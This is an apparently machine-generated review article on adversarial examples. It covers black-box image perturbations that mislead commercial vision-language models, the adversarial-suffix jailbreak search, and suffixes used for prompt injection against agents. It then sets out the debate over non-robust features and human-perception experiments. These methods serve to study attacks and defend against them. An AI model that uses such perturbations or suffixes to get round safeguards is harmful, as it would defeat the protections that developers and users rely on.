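# Persistent adversarial vulnerability of frontier language and vision-language models

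## Adversarial examples and the argument from features people cannot perceive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, often with changes that people do not notice or cannot read. Spam filters faced crude versions of the problem in the early 2000s. By 2014 researchers had shown that deep neural networks, which were then becoming the dominant method in image recognition, would misclassify photographs after changes too small to see. The weakness has persisted through several generations of models, and researchers still disagree about its cause and what it reveals about how networks represent the world.

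In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered a photograph of a pizza so slightly that a person still sees a pizza. Using eight publicly available image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, they adjusted the pixels in up to 300 small steps until the encoders gave the pizza much the same numbers as a picture of elephants. They then gave the photograph to three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through their ordinary web pages. All three described elephants in their natural surroundings, even though the attackers had no access to the models' inner workings.

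Text attacks look different. A chatbot will normally refuse a request for bomb-making instructions because its developers trained it to. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) added a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), called an adversarial suffix, to the end of such requests. A computer search started from filler, tried many single-token swaps at each step, and kept the swap that most raised the probability of a reply beginning "Sure, here is". The resulting suffix was mostly gibberish, but it also worked on models that weren't used in the search, succeeding in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though in only 2.1% on Claude. Any input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, whether gibberish or fluent prose, is called a jailbreak.

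### Basic terms

The three models that reported elephants are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Many combine an image encoder with a language model. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel may change, usually expressed as a fraction of 255 brightness levels. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy allowed 16/255, about 6% of the range from darkest to brightest. Text has no close equivalent, because a token can't be changed by 6%. Readers also notice a gibberish suffix immediately, even though they can't make sense of it.

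An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a tiny change to each part of the input would alter the output. Without that access, it is black-box. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker used to compute it. The model used to compute the attack is called a surrogate because it stands in for the target. The pizza attack was therefore a black-box transfer attack with eight surrogates.

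Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, which differs from study to study. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had a language model compare captions of the altered image and the target image on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted 0.3 or higher as a success. The stronger version of their attack, which may also query the target model, succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the rates for the same images were 45% and 11%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.5. Both teams also tested the older M-Attack, which reached 96% on GPT-5 in the first paper and 29% on GPT-5.4 in the second. On Claude 4.6 models, however, it did worse in the first paper (9%) than in the second (43%), so the threshold cannot be the whole explanation, and percentages from different papers should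 not be ranked together.

### The alien-features argument

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of why these attacks work. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A measure of how furry an image looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixels that nobody would think of computing. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1.

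A feature f is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label y, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over the data. It is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label when an adversary picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for every input x, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and the permitted perturbation can push it 0.5 in the wrong direction. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack its correlation falls to −0.2, and using it makes a classifier less accurate.

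The argument is that training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use any predictive signal it can find, with no preference for the ones people recognize, such as a tail or a pair of ears. Ordinary image collections contain signals that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. An adversarial perturbation reverses some of those signals and leaves the visible ones unchanged, so a person still sees the original object. Because the signals are in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn similar ones, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

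Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as models rely on features people cannot perceive, we should not expect explanations of those models to be "both human-meaningful and faithful". In their view, this has to be fixed during training, by building in human preferences about features.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner described an odd consequence of this picture. Progress in some sciences might come to depend on features that people find inscrutable, and some of those features might be real but perceptible only to what Buckner called "alien" perception. This line of thought can be called the alien-features argument.

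The argument's other historical support is texture bias. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When the answer matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it only 22.1% of the time. That finding is now disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time and found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when local shape was scrambled. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) documents that the texture cue also carried shape information. Even if the original finding holds, people can see elephant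 skin, so texture bias could at most show that networks weigh visible cues differently than people do.

### Two claims, and the premise between them

The argument is that networks rely on predictive patterns people do not perceive (non-human features), and that people therefore cannot get faithful, understandable explanations of networks trained in the ordinary way (opacity). These two claims need to be considered separately.

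The "therefore" needs another premise, that people can understand a pattern only if they can perceive it. This is false as a general rule. People can't see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees into a flower, but botanists photograph them through a filter and explain what they are for. The phrase "human-meaningful" can mean either "visible to a person looking at the image" or "intelligible to a person who studies the matter", and if a feature is imperceptible, that rules out only the first.

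The published exchange over the 2019 paper already contained examples. Gabriel Goh made pictures of useful non-robust features for simple linear models. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues welcomed these in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) as a first step towards visualising such features in real datasets. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described models that classify images from their high-frequency component alone, which is the fine detail left after filtering out the broad areas of light and dark. These filtered images look meaningless, but saying that a model uses fine detail is an understandable start to an explanation.

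Ilyas and colleagues also made a narrower argument, which is sound. Some explanation methods adjust their output to look sensible, for instance by favouring smooth, object-shaped regions. If a network depends on patterns with no such shape, these adjustments hide part of what drives its decisions, and the explanation is unfaithful. This is a problem for explanations that only highlight what the viewer can already see, but the remaining patterns could still be described in some other way. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, have since extracted many readable features from large language models trained in the ordinary way.

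A network can also be opaque without using non-human features. It could use only whiskers, ears and fur, but combine them in so many weighted ways that no one could follow the calculation. Evidence that a network is opaque therefore does little to show that it uses non-human features, and vice versa. Adversarial attacks are mainly relevant to whether it uses non-human features.

### Four tests and their rivals

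If that claim is right, adversarial perturbations should carry real information about the data, go unnoticed by people, work across independently trained models, and persist as models improve. Each of these predictions can be tested, but each also follows from at least one rival explanation, so confirming it supports the claim less than it first appears to.

If adversarial perturbations carry real information about image classes, a network that learns only from the patterns in them should do better than chance on untouched images. Ilyas and colleagues reported this for standard image collections, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same design to medical images. Goh's rival explanation is leakage. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by at most 0.1. The attack cannot flip the feature, so the feature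 is robust, and it may be entirely visible to people. But the attack can still shift it by 0.1 towards whatever label the experimenter has assigned at random, and a new network can learn from these shifts over thousands of images. The network would then be learning real information, but from very small changes to a feature that people may be able to perceive. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that this can happen and pointed to a second dataset they had built to control for it.

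Even a clean pass would not settle two issues. First, some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed such "bugs" in 2019, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) focuses on the distinction between them and examples that do exploit useful features. Second, a useful pattern may still be an artefact. Buckner compares such patterns to lens flare, which can help with prediction although it comes from the camera and not the scene. Similarly, 2023 work summarised in *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where a network learns from labelled examples.

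**Perception.** People generally miss these perturbations, but any pattern becomes invisible if it is faint enough, even a drawing of an elephant. A perturbation that stays meaningless when its contrast is turned up would be evidence for features people cannot perceive. Some of the strongest recent attacks do not fit that description. When Nie and colleagues amplified the perturbations from their own method, they found contours and object-like structures belonging to the target image. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) also reports clearer target-related shapes in the attacks that succeed. Its participants judged roughly 30% of the altered images to be perturbed at a budget of 16/255, so "imperceptible" overstates how well perturbations are hidden at a setting many of these papers use.

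**Transfer.** Independently trained models may fail on the same altered input because they share features that people cannot perceive, but also because they have similar training data or components. Zou and colleagues computed their suffixes partly on Vicuna, an open model whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. They suggested that this training might explain why the attack worked much better on GPT models than on others. Image attacks raise a similar worry because the surrogates are often versions of CLIP, a family of encoders that learn to match pictures with captions. If commercial models contain similar encoders or learned from similar captions, they are not independent in the sense the test requires.

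A competing explanation is that attacks may transfer because they disturb features that people and networks share. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues for this using adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images and so rely more on robust features. Perturbations computed on these networks transfer more widely than those computed on ordinary networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that ordinary classifiers shared almost no adversarial sensitivity, whereas adversarially trained ones consistently shared some. Under the alien-features argument, we would expect the opposite, because ordinary classifiers are supposed to rely on the same hidden signals.

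If adversarial vulnerability came from overfitting, meaning that a network had learned accidents of its particular training sample, then more data and better training should reduce it. If it came from useful features that people cannot perceive, it should persist, because a better model would probably still use them. But several accounts that don't involve such features also predict persistence. In a geometric account, nearly every point in a space with very many dimensions may lie close to some boundary between classes, whatever the classes are based on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another account. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer of the network has dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere. An attacker could exploit this interference even if people could recognise every feature.

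Nie and colleagues misled ten commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, in 77% of attempts on average. Text suffixes have succeeded much less often. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes computed on the small open model Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they were meant to slip instructions to an AI agent, a somewhat different goal from that of Zou and colleagues. Developers may have trained their models against gibberish. The geometric account offers another reason. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives an attacker about 150,000 numbers to adjust in small steps, while a suffix has only a few dozen positions, each of which must hold a whole token.

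## Experiments on image classifiers: do perturbations carry real information?

The claim of non-human features began with small image classifiers. With these, unlike with a commercial model, researchers can alter the training images, train a new network from scratch and see what it has learned. The central experiments are those of Ilyas and colleagues, who treat a classifier as a weighted vote among features. For an input x it computes

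C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f · f(x)),

where w_f is the weight on feature f, b is a constant, and sgn takes the sign of the total, which gives a label of +1 or −1. A useful feature, again, is one that correlates with the correct label y, and it is non-robust if an attack can reverse that correlation.

In the simplest version, training minimises −E[y·(b + Σ w_f · f(x))], where E is the average over the data. Putting more weight on any useful feature lowers this quantity, whether or not the feature is robust.

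### How weak signals add up to a fragile rule

Suppose each of 10,000 inputs equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the label from the sign of a single input works only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the signal at 0.03 but divides the noise by 100 (the square root of 10,000), to 0.01. The signal is then three times the standard deviation of the noise, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

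If an attacker shifts every input by 0.06 against the label, the average moves from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label, and the classifier becomes wrong in about 99.9% of cases. Each shift is only 6% of the noise already on that input. When the average is scaled to variance 1, the attack changes its correlation with the label from 0.95 to −0.95.

Suppose there is also one input that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A shift of 0.06 hardly affects it, so it is robust. A classifier trained for accuracy will still rely almost entirely on the average, which gives 99.9% accuracy, and forcing it to be robust lowers its accuracy by about five percentage points. A similar tradeoff occurs with real images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, adversarial training lowered accuracy on a set of tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%.

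If the 10,000 inputs were pixels, the fragile rule would be that slightly brighter images belong to class +1. People might never notice the difference in brightness, but they would easily understand the rule.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found something similar in real photographs. Goh plotted how useful and how fragile each of the main directions of variation was in pictures of trucks and frogs. No single direction was both very useful and very fragile, but adding up many fragile, weakly predictive ones produced a feature that was both, much as averaging does in the example. In a related result, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that ordinary training leads networks to learn mainly non-robust features when those are dense in the data and robust ones are sparse.

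Neither result shows how much a real network depends on such sums, and results from simple data can be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on bell-curve data like that in the example, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy even if an arbitrarily strong adversary has altered its training set, though this does not happen with real photographs.

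### The robustified set and the mislabelled set

Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. They limited the total size of a perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1) rather than the change to each pixel. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 2/255.

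One experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. The researchers first trained a robust network on attacked images. For each training image, they took another random image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the training image. They gave the result the training image's label. Patterns that the robust network ignored should then be unrelated to the labels. They trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

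| Training images and method | Accuracy on normal images | Under attack, total change 0.25 | Under attack, total change 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

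Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network more robust, so the data must contribute to the vulnerability. But later tests found a smaller gain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 12.37% accuracy for a network trained on a robustified set, under a stronger set of attacks with a budget of 4/255 per pixel. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0% for such a network at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

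These two papers explain the gap differently. Li and colleagues took it as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. In the 2026 paper, most successful attacks at 8/255 appeared to use fragile features that the new network had relearned from the robustified images. The researchers think this happens because robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so a network trained in the ordinary way can still learn the fragile parts.

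The better-known experiment instead tries to leave only non-robust features to learn from. The researchers trained an ordinary network and chose a wrong class for each training image. They perturbed the image, with a total change of at most 0.5, until the network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat to a person but is now labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on untouched, correctly labelled ones.

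With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3%. In a stricter version, every image took the label of the next class in the list, so all cats were labeled deer. A network that learned from the visible content would call real cats deer and get nearly everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7% and gave the next-class answer for only 16.2% of test images. It also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

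The next-class version is the important one because Goh identified leakage, in which perturbations slightly strengthen features that people can see. One of the original controls suggests that this leakage is not negligible. Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network, whose features a small change should not be able to reverse. A new network trained on the random-label version still scored 25.2%, while one trained on the next-class version scored only 5.8%.

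The medical-image study used only random labels, so leakage may have raised its accuracy, which was 59.24% on the tissue images (guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays (guessing gives 50%). On most of its datasets, networks trained only on the perturbations did little better than chance once the test images were blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded.

In another comment on the 2019 paper, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the old one, and showed that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images without any perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the old network passes its features to the new one, as they had hypothesized, and that this works even when the new network has a different design. In their example, a mediocre classifier labels anything on a green background "frog". A second network trained on those labels would learn that green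 suggests frogs, which is true often enough to help. But people can see a green background too, so learning from labels that look wrong does not by itself show that the features are hidden from people.

### Bugs as well as features

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) built perturbations that contain almost nothing useful. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on the same task. Each step of the attack pushed the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten networks' answers correct. At 8/255 per pixel, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran used these images in the next-class experiment, the new network scored 2.5% on normal images. It had learned from the visible content, so it gave the next class's name 75.9% of the time.

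In Nakkiran's comparison run with the standard attack, the network scored 23.7% on normal images but gave the next-class answer for 40.4%, so it had relied more on the visible content than on the perturbations. When the attack was limited by total change instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Engstrom and colleagues had cited their own figures, 43.7% and 16.2%, as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features, but that preference evidently depends on the kind of attack and perhaps on the network.

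A toy problem in the same comment shows that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contains no fragile pattern. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer after a shift of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data left the network robust.

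Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They said they had meant that only some adversarial examples exploit useful features, and that fixing bugs will therefore not end the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Their account predicts this pairing because it attributes both transfer and learning to useful features. In their own tests, the network designs that learned most from the next-class set were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

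Their definition of a non-robust feature is weaker than their experiments. Nakkiran called it vacuous because it implies that every dataset has non-robust features. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that matches it on all the real data and differs only elsewhere. Goh's other construction exposes a related flaw. It adds a fragile measurement that has nothing to do with the class to a robust, useful feature, such as the colour of the sky. An attack on the fragile part can reverse the sum, so the sum counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part is useful. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this, but argued that the next-class experiment rules out such features as an explanation of their results. If the network relied on them, an attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the sky paired with the wrong label, so the new network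 would fail on normal images.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how common each of the two proposed kinds of adversarial example is by attacking one network and then showing the altered image to four others that differ only in their random starting weights. It measures how far the four networks' combined answer moves, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 suggests that the attack exploited a bug in the first network, and a high score suggests that it exploited a pattern in the data.

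At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Small perturbations thus mostly exploited bugs, and larger ones almost always affected something the networks had in common.

After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial images kept their false label about 95% of the time, but about 86% of images made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, cut the share of low scores at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of perturbation needed to alter the shared features.

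The estimate assumes that whatever transfers among these networks comes from the data. But all five networks have the same design and training images, so it would also count a weakness caused by their design as a feature. The researchers expect a continuum between the two kinds.

### Hidden patterns or fragments of visible ones

A perturbation can carry real information that is familiar to people. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. To test this, they trained networks on mislabelled sets, where only non-robust features should help, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, these networks should do no better than chance.

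On CIFAR-10, a network trained with random wrong labels scored 21% to 23% on images robustified at different strengths. With stricter relabelling, which controls for leakage, it scored 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Springer and colleagues regard these scores as a lower bound, since the visible content in the training set pushes the network towards wrong answers. Their results on nine groups of ImageNet photographs were clearer, with scores of 22% to 24% compared with about 11% for guessing.

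The inference depends on the robustified images containing no separate fragile patterns, and the 2026 finding that networks learn fragile features from such images casts some doubt on that. However, that finding was explained by suggesting that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, which is close to what Springer and colleagues proposed. Either way, at least some non-robust features are probably ordinary visual detail, so it is too strong to call them "features people do not perceive".

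Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are generally useful. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them using methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on the original images. Every method kept at least 79% of its accuracy with robust images, but the lowest figure with non-robust images was 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that have little use outside training with labels.

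That test is somewhat unfair to faint patterns. A picture in the non-robust set still mostly shows the random image it started from, and a method that never sees the label is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern from another class. Low scores may therefore mean only that the patterns are weak. The same paper's transfer results are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred between different network designs trained with labels, but transferred poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. If any good learner could find non-robust features in the data, transfer should depend less on the training method.

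### From small classifiers to frontier models

The next-class experiment is good evidence that ordinary photographs contain fragile patterns from which a network can learn something true. It is hard to repeat on a frontier vision-language model because someone would have to perturb a large share of the training images, pair them with wrong captions and train a new model from scratch. The experiments above mostly used convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, on images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The medical-image researchers expect similar results from newer designs and larger images but say this still needs to be verified.

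Training methods differ too. CLIP and similar encoders learn from captions, which work somewhat like labels. The networks that Li and colleagues trained without labels were also trained without text, so their results do not show how much CLIP relies on non-robust features. The estimated shares of bugs may not carry over either. On CIFAR-10, bugs had almost disappeared by a budget of 8/255, and many attacks on vision-language models use 16/255, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives the attacker about 49 times as many values to adjust as a CIFAR-10 image.

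Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was at least 90% confident, then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real images of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. The result extended to CLIP, a larger encoder, where samples chosen to closely match a caption varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions. A set that extends in nearly every direction lies close to any given image, so a small change is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets varied in fewer directions were more robust.

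This helps to explain why larger encoders are vulnerable too, but it doesn't show that they rely on non-human features. CLIP's set for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as its sets for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", so an image can lie close to a set that corresponds to nothing real. But geometry alone would not explain how a network can learn real classes from perturbations. The same model could be vulnerable because of its geometry, its reliance on non-human features, and superposition, the interference between overlapping features described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

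Even for small classifiers, these experiments do not measure what people can perceive. "Non-robust" describes how a feature responds to a perturbation. The idea that such features are invisible or meaningless to people comes mostly from researchers looking at the images, and testing it requires studies with human observers.

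## Experiments with human observers

"Imperceptible" can mean that people don't notice a change to an image, that they notice it but find it meaningless, or that it has no effect on what they say the image shows. In a familiar example, a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change of less than 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too small to store in an ordinary image file. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that people see no meaningful structure in that perturbation even when it is magnified. This would support the claim that networks use features people don't, but it is an informal observation, and the paper's experiment tested a different kind of perturbation.

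### Do perturbations influence people?

Elsayed and colleagues designed their attack to have a chance of working on people. They computed it on ten image classifiers at once and blurred each classifier's input roughly as the eye does, so the attack could not depend on detail too fine for people to see. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns, then pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbation budget was 32/255, which is large enough to notice.

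A perturbation might cause mistakes simply by making a picture harder to see, so as a control the researchers turned each one upside down before adding it. This left it just as strong but almost harmless to networks. Accuracy was lower with the upright version than with the upside-down one for 22 of 35 people shown cats and dogs, 16 of 24 shown spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 shown broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People in all three groups picked the attack's target more often than chance.

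People with unlimited time generally still named the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which their classifiers lacked, might protect people. They also suggested that people may have their own adversarial examples, which attacks computed on such classifiers do not find.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what appears to be the same experiment, since the participant counts match in every group. The upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones. In an untimed version with cats and dogs, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%, so part of the effect may come from perturbations hiding useful parts of the image.

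Their later experiments had no time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, which are typical of attacks on models. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants. On average, people chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and by 5 to 7 points in the other two.

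In the most convincing of these experiments, the researchers perturbed one version of a photograph towards one wrong class and the other version towards another. People's choices changed depending on which of the two classes they were asked about, so they were not simply picking the sharper or less distorted picture. The effect was very weak, however. At a perturbation size of 2/255, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to compute the attack.

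Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. People were more influenced by perturbations that contained stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. This suggests that attacks partly add faint versions of things people can see, roughly as Goh's leakage argument implies.

Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks affect people more than those computed on standard networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that even small perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks could strongly disrupt people's judgements or push them towards a chosen category. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a similar difference in networks used to model brain scans. Perturbations revealed brain-like patterns in adversarially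 trained networks but not in standard ones. Both results fit the idea that standard networks depend more on patterns that matter little to people.

### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess what a machine had called an image. Most of their experiments used "fooling images", generated patterns that a network confidently labels as an object, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Across eight online experiments with 1,800 people, they reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) recalculated the results as average agreement.

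| Images and task | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the network's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
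| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ so much because a participant who matched the network on only two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it above chance. Zhou and Firestone also included half of the participants with exactly one match in that group. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network above chance. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on half the images.

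Even 74% agreement does not require much shared perception. Someone who could rule out the wrong label by colour on half the trials, and guessed on the rest, would score 75%. Dujmović and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by choosing harder alternatives. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other options. Over ten such images, average agreement was 28.5%, where chance was 25%. With randomly chosen alternatives, it was 49.8%. The network had chosen its label from a thousand options with more than 99% confidence.

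Above-chance guessing shows that people get some relevant information from an image, but not necessarily from the feature the network used. A person might choose "volcano" because a curve in the image is orange, while the network responds to a finer pattern in the same curve. To show that the feature is shared, researchers would have to change only that feature and see whether both answers change. Forced choice also hides how little people may recognise, so *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives participants a "Cannot tell" button.

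Some images seem to mean nothing to people. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images that networks labelled confidently, and people matched them to the labels no better than chance. They also selected images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on these more than 90% of the time, but a person choosing from plausible alternatives agreed with a network only about 10% of the time. This seems to count against Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to an attack's target if the attack is visible and transfers well.

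Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture, but they thought this might be due more to the limits of human eyesight than to a difference in how people and networks classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because changes of colour or pose also mislead networks. People see these changes clearly and ignore them, so the networks' errors, like texture bias, are not evidence of patterns that people cannot perceive.

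Zhou and Firestone also pointed out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A standard classifier can't make that distinction, because it has to choose the best label on its list. Some of its apparently bizarre answers may therefore reflect the task it was given.

### Images that networks recognise and people do not

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested which differences between images a network ignores. They recorded one layer's response to a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same response in that layer. The resulting image is called a model metamer. Later layers also respond almost identically, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. If people ignored the same differences, they would recognise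 the object in the metamer too.

In the first experiment, 22 people viewed metamers from five standard image networks and assigned each to one of 16 categories. They did worse with metamers from later layers and were close to chance with those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained on larger datasets, trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture. In a version with speech, people picked a word from 793 options and again did much worse with metamers from later layers.

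These experiments show that networks recognise images that people cannot. They do not show that the metamers contain a hidden pattern found in real photographs. If the metamers contained such a pattern, we would expect other accurate networks to recognise them, but those networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of the mismatch between networks and people is specific to each network, which makes it look more like Nakkiran's bugs than like a signal that all networks learn from the data.

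Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, however, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant, which suggests that making a network harder to attack does not necessarily make it more like a person.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four adversarially trained classifiers with human observers. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of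 the time, compared with 48.6% to 51.3% for the classifiers.

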